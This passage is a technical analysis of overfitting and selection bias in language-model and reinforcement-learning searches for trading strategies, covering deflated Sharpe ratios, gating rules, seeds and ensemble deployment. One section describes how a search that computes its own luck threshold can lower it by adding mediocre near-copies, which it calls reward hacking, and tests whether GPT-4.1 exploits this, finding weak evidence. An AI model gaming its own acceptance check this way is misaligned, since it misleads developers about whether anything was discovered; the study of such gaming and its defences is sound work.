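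Human researchers' knowledge seems to have made less difference. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) compared published predictors with ones found by mechanically searching accounting ratios. After the original sample ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the mined ones kept 51%. A convincing explanation for a signal is also weak evidence that it came from research. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) had language models write three papers for each mined signal, giving a different theoretical justification in each paper.

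Well-informed proposals from a language model are not a reason to count fewer trials. Suppose an agent proposes 100 independent strategies that all have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 instead of zero, and tests them on five years of data. The winner's expected measured ratio rises from 1.13 to 1.63, but 1.13 of that is still luck. The agent's knowledge already raises the score, so lowering the trial count as well would count that knowledge twice. Knowledge does make a strategy that passes more likely to be good, because fewer of the candidates were worthless.

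*MadEvolve* also argues that the usual formula is too strict because each candidate builds on earlier ones, so the trials aren't independent. This is true of near-copies, whose scores benefit from the same luck. But an agent that combines the lucky parts of earlier candidates can score far above the usual threshold, as happened with the portfolio of worthless agents chosen for their test-year profits.

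## When the search can lower its own threshold

Researchers normally apply the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) after a search has ended. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (November 2026), Gençay used the DSR's luck threshold during the search to decide which strategies the program accepts. This can save money, because the search can stop once its results look no better than luck. But the program calculates the threshold from its own trials, so trying a useless strategy can make the next one easier to accept. Lowering the threshold this way is reward hacking of the correction, because it adds no evidence for any strategy.

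In the August study's language-model search, the program recalculates the threshold after each backtest. The threshold is √V × K(N), where N is the number of Sharpe ratios in the program's ledger and V is their variance. A new strategy becomes the current choice only if it beats both the best score so far and the threshold. When the search ends, the program checks its choice against the final threshold and reports "no certifiable discovery" if nothing passes.

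The final check only compares the score with the threshold, so it is weaker than requiring a DSR of 0.95. A score exactly at the threshold has a DSR of 0.5. The winner of the August study's hundred-candidate search had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 against a threshold of 1.21, so it would have passed the final check even though its DSR was below 0.95.

### Why an average candidate lowers the threshold

Suppose a ledger holds N scores, and the next candidate's score equals their average. The new score adds nothing to the sum of squared distances from the mean, but the program now divides that sum by N instead of N − 1. This multiplies V by (N − 1)/N, which lowers √V by a fraction of about 1/(2N).

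The extra trial also raises K(N). For large N, K(N) is roughly √(2 ln N), which grows by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N) per trial. The net change in the threshold, as a fraction, is about

−(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N)

This is negative whenever ln N is greater than 1. With the exact formula for K(N), an average candidate lowers the threshold once the ledger has at least four trials. Gençay calls this effect "variance dilution".

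At N = 30, the approximations give a 1.67% fall in the threshold from the variance and a 0.49% rise from the count. The exact figures are 1.68% and 0.65%, so the threshold falls by about 1% overall. The table below starts with 30 scores that have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | 30 trials | One average trial added | 30 average trials added |
|---|---|---|---|
| √V | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.351 |
| K(N) | 2.07 | 2.09 | 2.35 |
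| Threshold | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.82 |

Adding one average candidate barely changes the threshold, but adding 30 lowers it by a fifth. The threshold should not have fallen, because the first 30 trials had just as many chances to be lucky as before.

Suppose the original scores averaged zero and the best was 0.95, below the threshold of 1.04. After the 30 average trials, a slightly altered copy of that strategy with a score of 0.96 would pass, because including its score would raise the threshold only to 0.87.

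At N = 30, any candidate that scores within about 0.8 standard deviations of the mean lowers the threshold. More than half of the scores in a normal distribution fall in that range. In an ordinary search, more extreme scores raise the threshold again, but a search that produced only mediocre variations would have no such scores to offset the decline.

### Two defences and their costs

Gençay's first defence is a floor on V. If the measured variance is below 0.12, a figure taken from the ledgers of earlier searches, the program uses 0.12 instead. Once V reaches the floor, further average candidates raise the threshold, because V stays fixed while K(N) grows.

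A floor on V limits how far the threshold can fall but doesn't stop it from falling. In the example, the 30 average trials reduce V from 0.25 to 0.123, just above the floor, so the threshold would still drop to 0.82. A floor of 0.2, the variance that luck alone produces over five years, would have kept the threshold at about 1.05.

The floor makes the test too strict for a search among very similar strategies, because their scores are naturally close together. In the earlier example of 100 worthless strategies with correlations of 0.9, a floor of 0.12 raises the threshold from 0.36 to 0.88, and a floor of 0.2 raises it to 1.13.

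The other defence is to use the highest threshold reached so far, so it can never fall. This stops dilution completely, but one terrible candidate can then raise the threshold permanently. If the 31st strategy in the example trades too often and has a ratio of −3, the threshold jumps from 1.04 to 1.52. A later strategy with a true ratio of 1 and five years of data would have about a 12% chance of exceeding the new threshold, compared with 47% for the old one.

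Gençay also points out that this rule discourages exploration. Once a search has a strategy above the threshold, trying an unusual candidate could permanently raise the threshold and make that strategy fail the final check. Near-copies of average strategies are safer to try, although each one uses up a trial and can't become the new best.

Zhang's fixed conditions avoid the problem, because no candidate can change the conditions another must meet. The system also accepts at most two candidates from the same family of ideas. However, the conditions for passing the discovery stage don't become stricter as the number of trials grows, and Zhang corrects the validation test only for the number of finalists, at most three.

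### Why an effective number makes it worse

Replacing N with the effective number of trials inside the search would make the threshold much easier to lower, although it seems a natural way to allow for near-copies.

Suppose the first 30 strategies in the example are independent, and the 30 added trials are near-perfect copies of one average strategy. Under the Kish formula, adding the copies reduces the effective number of trials from 30 to about 3.6. K then falls to about 1, while √V falls to 0.35 as before. The threshold therefore drops from 1.04 to about 0.35, whereas with the full count of 60 it would drop only to 0.82.

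Counting every trial at least makes K(N) rise as the copies accumulate, which is why Gençay uses the full count during the search. Counting each cluster of similar strategies as one trial, and measuring V between clusters, would avoid the problem in this example because all the copies would fall into one cluster. But copies altered just enough to form new clusters would lower the threshold again.

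### A scripted test of dilution

Gençay tested the derivation on realistic scores by replaying the recorded trials of 12 earlier searches. A script, not a language model, inserted 30 near-average candidates at the 30th trial.

| Threshold | Median change during the 30 added trials | Searches that accepted a new strategy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −0.18 | 4 of 12 |
| Floor on V | −0.05 | 1 of 12 |
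| Never allowed to fall | No fall in any search | 1 of 12 |

The undefended threshold fell in every search, so the effect doesn't depend on the idealised scores used in the derivation. In one search, Gençay also varied the number of added candidates. Adding 15 lowered the threshold by 0.11, and adding 45 lowered it by 0.24.

### What the model did when it could see the threshold

Neither the derivation nor the scripted test shows that a language model would exploit dilution. Gençay looked for signs of this by varying what GPT-4.1 saw between proposals, without asking it to lower the threshold. In some searches the model saw only the raw results. In others it also saw the current threshold, how far the latest score was from that threshold and how many trials the search had used.

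Gençay counted a candidate as a near-copy if its returns had a correlation of at least 0.95 with an earlier candidate's. When the threshold could fall, the median share of near-copies was 69% if the model was shown the threshold and 65% if it wasn't. The median was 64% when the model was shown a threshold that couldn't fall. Gençay had predicted that the effect of showing the threshold would depend on whether it could fall.

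That is weak evidence of exploitation. Each figure is the median of three searches. The difference of 4 percentage points shrinks to 1 if a strategy must have a correlation of at least 0.99 to count as a near-copy, and to zero if the cutoff is 0.90. Near-copies are also an indirect measure of exploitation, because copying a strategy lowers the threshold only if that strategy's score is close to average, and copying an unusually good one raises the threshold.

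The high starting rate may matter more than the small increase. GPT-4.1 produced about 65 near-copies per 100 candidates without seeing the threshold, so a search could lower V by accident. Claude Sonnet 5 produced fewer, about 44 per 100.

### What the 53 searches reported

The full study covered 53 searches by the two models, using the same stocks and exchange-traded funds as the August study. Most searches were limited to 100 new candidates. Gençay fixed the main plan before running the searches. The program applied the threshold in 37 gated searches, and 36 of them accepted no candidates. All 16 ungated searches reported a winner, but an ungated search always reports its highest scorer, so the comparison shows only what the gate changed.

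On held-out data, the 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio included zero in all 53 searches. When a gated search accepted nothing, Gençay tested the last strategy that had passed at the time of its own trial, or the starting strategy if none had. The one accepted strategy had a held-out ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. The searches provide much less evidence than 53 independent tests would, because they reused the same data and starting strategies, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeatedly selected identical strategies from different seeds.

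If the threshold were accurate, luck alone should have produced about 16 acceptances in the 37 searches, not one, because the best of 100 independent worthless strategies exceeds its own expected value about 44% of the time. The threshold was therefore probably too high for these searches, partly because about 100 trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent return streams. Money-losing candidates may also have raised the threshold by increasing V.

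Gençay estimates that using effective numbers would have lowered the final thresholds by 0.19 to 0.36. This range probably overstates the correction needed, because V already reflects some of the correlation. Still, the overcount may have raised the threshold by more than the 0.18 by which the scripted candidates lowered it.

### Stopping early, and the discoveries it could miss

Gençay also tried ending a search once the threshold had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. All three searches with this rule ended after 8 or 9 trials, counting the starting strategies. Each cost about $0.10 in model fees, compared with $1.80 for a full search, and the held-out intervals overlapped those of the full searches. Early stopping also leaves less time for dilution. In the scripted test, this rule would have ended every search before the script added any candidates.

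The rule risks stopping a search before it finds a good strategy. When Gençay applied the rule to the recorded searches, the median search stopped after two new candidates and the longest after 16, so a model that would have found a good strategy on its fiftieth attempt would not have reached it.

Another rule gave each search a budget of 100 units, deducted one unit per trial and added 20 whenever the program accepted a new best strategy. In principle, dilution could earn back the units it used under this rule, since a lower threshold means more rewards and therefore more trials. In the scripted test it didn't, because the 30 added candidates used more units than an acceptance returned. The rule also saved no trials in the three live searches. Each earned a reward for a strategy that later failed the final check, and each ran to the full 100 candidates.

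The study can't show how many good strategies the gate rejected, because Gençay planted no strategy with a real edge. Some rejected strategies did fairly well. The gate accepted nothing in three searches that could use company accounts, while the winners of the three matching ungated searches had held-out Sharpe ratios of 0.52 to 0.77. But holding the stocks gave a ratio of 0.60 over the same period. Measuring missed discoveries would require a known improvement among the candidates. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) includes one in its tests of changes that AI agents make to their own prompts.

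### Thresholds that ignore the spread of scores

*PACE* also avoids dilution, because its threshold doesn't depend on other candidates' scores. The old and new versions of an agent answer the same questions, and the test starts with an imaginary stake of 1. When only one version is right, the test bets half the stake on the new version, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The test accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%.

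The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless changes could still produce up to five false acceptances on average. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) instead limits the expected share of acceptances that are false across the whole search. The required stake depends on a preset error budget and the number of earlier acceptances. After one acceptance, it is half what it would otherwise be. A search might lower the stake by splitting one real improvement into several small ones, but Guo limits this by requiring every improvement to exceed a margin fixed in advance.

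Guo's guarantee also requires evidence that was not used to design the candidate. In one simulation, choosing the best of 64 variants and testing it on the same data raised the false acceptance rate from 0.05% to 3.8%. Testing on new data brought the rate back down to 0.06%. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) allow some reuse of validation data but require stronger evidence when more of the data has been used before. Their guarantee holds only if the allowance they choose is at least as large as the bias that reuse causes.

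Trading searches have much less new data to use. For a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, even optimally sized bets would typically take about six years to turn a stake of 1 into 20, and the next candidate would need fresh data.

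## Choosing which trained agent to deploy

A developer with many trained agents has to decide which of them, if any, should trade real money. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Before training, fix the configurations, the number of seeds, the selection rule and the test period.
2. Save every run's daily returns, including those of failed runs, and subtract the return from buying and holding the same assets.
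3. Choose using the validation data only.
4. Shrink the winner's Sharpe ratio to estimate its true value.
5. Score only the winner on the test data, and only once.
6. Deploy it if the expected profit exceeds the cost of running it, and start with a small amount of money.

Suppose a developer has four years of validation data and two years of test data, trains 12 configurations from 10 seeds each, and saves 20 checkpoints per run. That makes 120 runs and 2,400 checkpoints. Because of step 2, a Sharpe ratio of zero in this example means the agent did no better than buy-and-hold.

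### How much of a lead is real

Over four years, each checkpoint's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 0.5, but agents that trade alike share much of their sampling error. The table assumes that daily returns have a correlation of 0.9 between checkpoints of one run, 0.6 between seeds of one configuration and 0.4 between configurations. It uses these correlations to split the sampling error into shared and independent parts, then adds assumed differences in true Sharpe ratios.

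| Source of difference | Standard deviation of true ratios | Standard deviation of luck | Share of a lead that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 0.20 | 0.22 | 44% |
| Seed, within a configuration | 0.10 | 0.27 | 12% |
| Checkpoint, within a run | 0.05 | 0.16 | 9% |

The last column gives the usual shrinkage multiplier, the variance of true Sharpe ratios divided by the total variance. The remaining luck, with a standard deviation of 0.32, is common to all 2,400 checkpoints, so it makes every score too high or too low together without affecting which checkpoint ranks first.

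Suppose the average ratio across all the agents is 0.4. The shared luck makes this average unreliable too. If the developer thinks the true average for a project like this typically lies about 0.32 from zero, shrinkage reduces the estimate from 0.4 to 0.2.

### Four selection rules

The developer could choose the best checkpoint, the best run (scored at its last checkpoint), or the configuration with the best average over its seeds. The other option is an ensemble, which splits the money equally among a configuration's ten agents. The winners' scores below are typical for this set-up.

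| Rule | Trials | Luck threshold if independent | Luck threshold with correlation | Winner's validation ratio | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 2,400 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.75 | 0.49 |
| Best run | 120 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 1.51 | 0.46 |
| Best configuration average | 12 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Best ensemble | 12 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.51 |

The best checkpoint is about 1.35 above the overall average of 0.2. Roughly 0.42 of that lead comes from its configuration, 0.57 from its seed and 0.36 from the choice of checkpoint. Multiplying each part by the share that is real leaves 0.19 + 0.07 + 0.03, or 0.29. Adding this to the average gives 0.49.

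The rules also differ in what you deploy. If you choose the best checkpoint or run, you deploy that exact set of weights. If you choose by configuration average, you deploy one of the configuration's agents, picked without looking at its score, so its expected Sharpe ratio is the configuration's average. With the ensemble, you deploy all ten agents. The ensemble's return is the average of theirs, but some of their fluctuations cancel, so its volatility is √(0.6 + 0.4/10), or 80%, of a single agent's, and its Sharpe ratio is 1.25 times the average.

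The ensemble and the best checkpoint are practically tied. Selecting a checkpoint exaggerates its performance much more, but it also captures some real differences between seeds. If true Sharpe ratios varied between seeds by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the best checkpoint would be clearly ahead, at about 0.65 against 0.53. The developer could check whether the seeds that did best in the first half of validation also did best in the second. But the expected correlation between halves is only about 0.06 if the ratios vary by 0.1 and 0.18 if they vary by 0.2. With 120 runs, its standard error is about 0.1, so the check might not distinguish the two cases.

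The ensemble is the safer choice because its estimate depends less on that assumption and a defective agent would control only a tenth of the money. The developer can also retrain the ensemble on more recent data without losing much, whereas retraining the best checkpoint would lose whatever set it apart from the others.

However, an ensemble can't fix agents that lose money on average. The Taiwanese agents' stock picks earned about half of what their trading cost. An ensemble of ten would still have trailed the average stock unless offsetting trades had cut those costs nearly in half.

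### What more seeds can settle

Averaging over seeds removes the luck of individual training runs, but the agents from every seed trade through the same market history. Xu and colleagues write that additional reruns "do not create independent market histories." In the example, the standard error of a configuration's average is 0.50 with one seed and 0.40 with ten, and it would still be 0.39 with a thousand.

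Using a large number of seeds can make a result look more certain than it is. Lin and colleagues measured how well each agent's daily ranking of stocks matched that day's returns. The correlation averaged 0.0043 across 100 seeds and was positive for 66 of them. A test that treats the seeds as independent gives a p-value of 0.00018. But all the seeds were tested on the same 345 days, and the standard error from the days alone is about 0.0054, which is larger than the average correlation. Lin and colleagues therefore reject the test as invalid.

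Developers still need several seeds to compare training methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten agents trained on a simulated robot task with identical settings except for the random seed. When the agents were split into two groups of five, the groups' results differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

Averaging over seeds can also change which method looks best. *PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) compared agents that trade an S&P 500 fund. With the main seed, the paper's method had the highest Sharpe ratio, 0.64. Over five seeds it averaged 0.62, and an agent trained with SAC had a higher average.

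Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds for such comparisons. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the 5% level, the standard approximation is

seeds per configuration = 15.7 × (s/Δ)²

where s is the standard deviation across seeds and Δ is the improvement. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the spread, and asks researchers to decide on the smallest improvement they would care about. The table gives approximate numbers, slightly raised where the formula is too low for small samples.

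| Standard deviation across seeds | Seeds to detect 0.1 | Seeds to detect 0.2 | Seeds to detect 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (Duong and Huynh's agent) | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.34 (this example) | 180 | 45 | 9 |
| 2.2 (the AlphaGen baseline) | 7,600 | 1,900 | 300 |

Duong and Huynh's spread is probably so small because a fixed rule determines 60% of each position.

These numbers of seeds are enough to detect a difference on one validation period, but the true ratios may not differ. Suppose one of the example's configurations has a true ratio 0.2 higher than another's. It will have the higher validation score 64% of the time with one seed, 72% with ten and only 74% with an unlimited number. Beyond ten seeds, data from more years or markets would help the developer more than extra seeds.

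### Ranking by the deflated Sharpe ratio

Ranking agents by their deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), or training them to maximise it, does not remove selection bias. Applying the same threshold to every agent leaves the ranking unchanged, as Gençay notes, so the developer still selects the same checkpoint, with the same luck in its score. Similarly, an agent rewarded for its score minus a constant can still profit from accidental patterns in the training data.

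The DSR can reorder candidates whose records differ in length, skewness or kurtosis, but the new order is not always sensible. If two candidates have the same Sharpe ratio and it is below the threshold, the one with the noisier estimate gets the higher DSR. For example, suppose two agents with normal returns both have a Sharpe ratio of 0.8 and the threshold is 1.2. The agent with four years of data has a DSR of 0.21, while the one with two years has 0.29.

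### Objectives that penalise overfitting

Another approach is to search with a score that favours steady, statistically convincing profits. Sheppert (2026), in *The GT-Score*, proposes

GT-Score = mean return × ln(z) × r² / downside deviation

Here z is the number of standard errors by which the mean return beats buy-and-hold, r² measures how consistent the returns are, and downside deviation counts only unfavourable volatility. Strategies with fewer than 50 trades receive a large penalty.

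Sheppert tested the score using three kinds of trading rule on the stocks of 50 large US companies. Each search tried 25 settings on four years of data, then tested the winner on two later years.

| Score used in the search | Training return | Validation return | Validation ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT-Score | 50.7% | 18.5% | 0.37 |
| Sharpe ratio | 95.2% | 17.1% | 0.18 |
| Sortino ratio (uses downside deviation) | 99.9% | 18.6% | 0.19 |
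| Profit | 100.9% | 19.0% | 0.19 |

The GT-Score does twice as well in the last column, which Sheppert emphasises, but the validation returns are nearly equal, so the improvement comes from choosing strategies with lower training returns. Choosing at random would also remove the exaggeration. In a separate experiment with 15 seeds, the GT-Score's winners returned 43.6% on test data, compared with 46–50% for the other scores. The GT-Score's winners also traded about 50% more often, and the main results leave out trading costs.

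The GT-Score may therefore give developers a more realistic idea of future returns, but there is little evidence that it finds better strategies. It also has no term for the number of settings tried, so trying more settings will still produce higher scores by luck.

### An experiment with planted edges

On real data, nobody knows which rejected strategies were good. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) solved this by adding known edges to simulated returns. Each search had 322 days of data and 40 candidates, five with a real edge. Zheng compared taking the best candidate with using a gate that also required a DSR of at least 0.95, profits in at least three of four sub-periods, a positive average return without the five best days, and a large enough sample. If no candidate passed, the gate selected none.

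| True Sharpe ratio of the real edges | False picks without the gate | Searches where the gate picked anything | False picks with the gate | Break-even cost of a false pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% | 0.7 |
| 1.3 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% | 2.9 |
| 2.5 | 1% | 60% | 0% | 39 |
| 5.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | – |

The first column converts Zheng's daily figures into annual Sharpe ratios. Zheng's conclusion that the gate removes false discoveries when edges are weak holds at a ratio of 1.3. But at 0.6, the gate allowed only about seven picks in 400 searches, and 40% of them were false.

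Zheng also compared the gate with a coin flip that accepted the best candidate just as rarely. In the long run, a coin flip has the same share of false picks as no gate. At a ratio of 1.3, the gate made roughly 19 picks, none of them false. That would be very unlikely at a 24% error rate, so the gate was doing more than picking less often. Tests with returns calibrated to Chinese exchange-traded funds gave similar results.

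An early version of the gate rejected every candidate in those tests, even candidates with a real edge and a t-statistic of 4, because it used total returns and the market's daily swings were three times as large as the strategies' own. After Zheng subtracted the market's return, the gate found edges of that strength in 98% of searches. A developer who skips step 2 of the procedure could make the same mistake and conclude that the agents are bad.

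### The cost of rejecting a good agent

*Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026) argues that empirical finance guards closely against false positives but not against missed effects. Clinical researchers can weigh the two by multiplying the probability of each error by its severity and adding the results, a method that *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) reviews.

Zheng doesn't estimate the loss from either mistake, but the last column of the table gives the break-even point, which is how many times a good pick's earnings a false pick must lose before the gate is worthwhile. At a ratio of 1.3, 100 searches without the gate make about 76 good picks and 24 false ones, while the gate makes about five good picks. The gate gives up 71 good picks to avoid 24 false ones, so a false pick would have to lose 2.9 times what a good one earns. The gate would be more worthwhile if fewer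 than one candidate in eight had a real edge, as may be true of many automated searches.

In the developer's example, all four winners would fail the usual DSR cut-off of 0.95, because their DSRs are between 0.86 and 0.90 even with the lower thresholds that allow for correlation. The developer still scores the ensemble on the two test years and gets a Sharpe ratio of 0.3. Its standard error is 0.71, compared with about 0.34 for the validation estimate, so the test result gets only about a fifth of the weight. Combining the two lowers the estimate from 0.51 to 0.47.

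Suppose the developer has $1 million to trade, the ensemble's returns relative to buy-and-hold have a volatility of 10%, and running it costs $15,000 a year. The expected gain is 0.47 × 10% × $1 million, or $47,000, which leaves $32,000 after costs. Rejecting the ensemble because of its DSR would give up that expected $32,000. Requiring the test ratio to be two standard errors above zero would be even stricter, because an ensemble with a true ratio of 0.5 would fail about 90% of the time.

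The decision depends on the assumptions about skill. If the agents' true average were zero and configurations differed half as much, the estimate would be about 0.1. The ensemble would then earn about $10,000 a year but cost $15,000 to run, so the developer should reject it.

### Starting small

Starting with part of the money limits the losses from a bad agent but delays the profits from a good one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly live trading shows that an agent is bad.

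It takes years to tell whether an ensemble's performance was luck. An ensemble with a true ratio of 0.47 would trail buy-and-hold in about 32% of years, compared with 50% for a worthless one, so dropping ensembles after one year behind buy-and-hold would reject many good ones.

A developer can detect faults in the simulation much sooner by comparing live returns with simulated returns for the same days. Suppose real trading costs 0.05% a day more than expected, and the daily gap between live and simulated returns otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.1%. The extra cost would be two standard errors from zero after 16 days. Reaching that threshold using only the ensemble's return relative to buy-and-hold would take about two and a half years. Trading with $100,000 for the first month would cost the developer about $3,500 in expected profit, which is a reasonable price for the check.

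In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) backtested 32 AI trading methods on 2025 data, advanced 14 to paper trading from June to September 2026, and traded four with real money for the last four weeks. The eight machine-learning methods that advanced had a median return of 36.0% in the 2025 backtest and −9.8% in paper trading. Backtests over the paper-trading dates had a median return of −17.4%, so poor execution doesn't explain the drop. Selection bias and a change in the market could both have contributed.

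Only one of the four live methods made money, and none beat Bitcoin. These results are little evidence about skill, because the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio over four weeks is about 3.6. But the live stage showed execution problems. The gap between intended and actual prices was about six times as large as in paper trading, and the profitable method earned 3.7% live but 10.1% on paper over the same dates.

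The developer should therefore deploy the ensemble with $100,000 for a month, then increase to the full amount if live and simulated returns agree. The developer should size the bets for the estimated ratio of 0.47, because sizing them for the validation ratio of 1.15 would make them almost two and a half times as large as they should be. Even a year with a ratio of −1 would lower the estimate only to about 0.34, still above the 0.15 needed to cover running costs. That calculation assumes an unchanging market, so the developer should stop sooner if there is separate evidence that the edge has disappeared.
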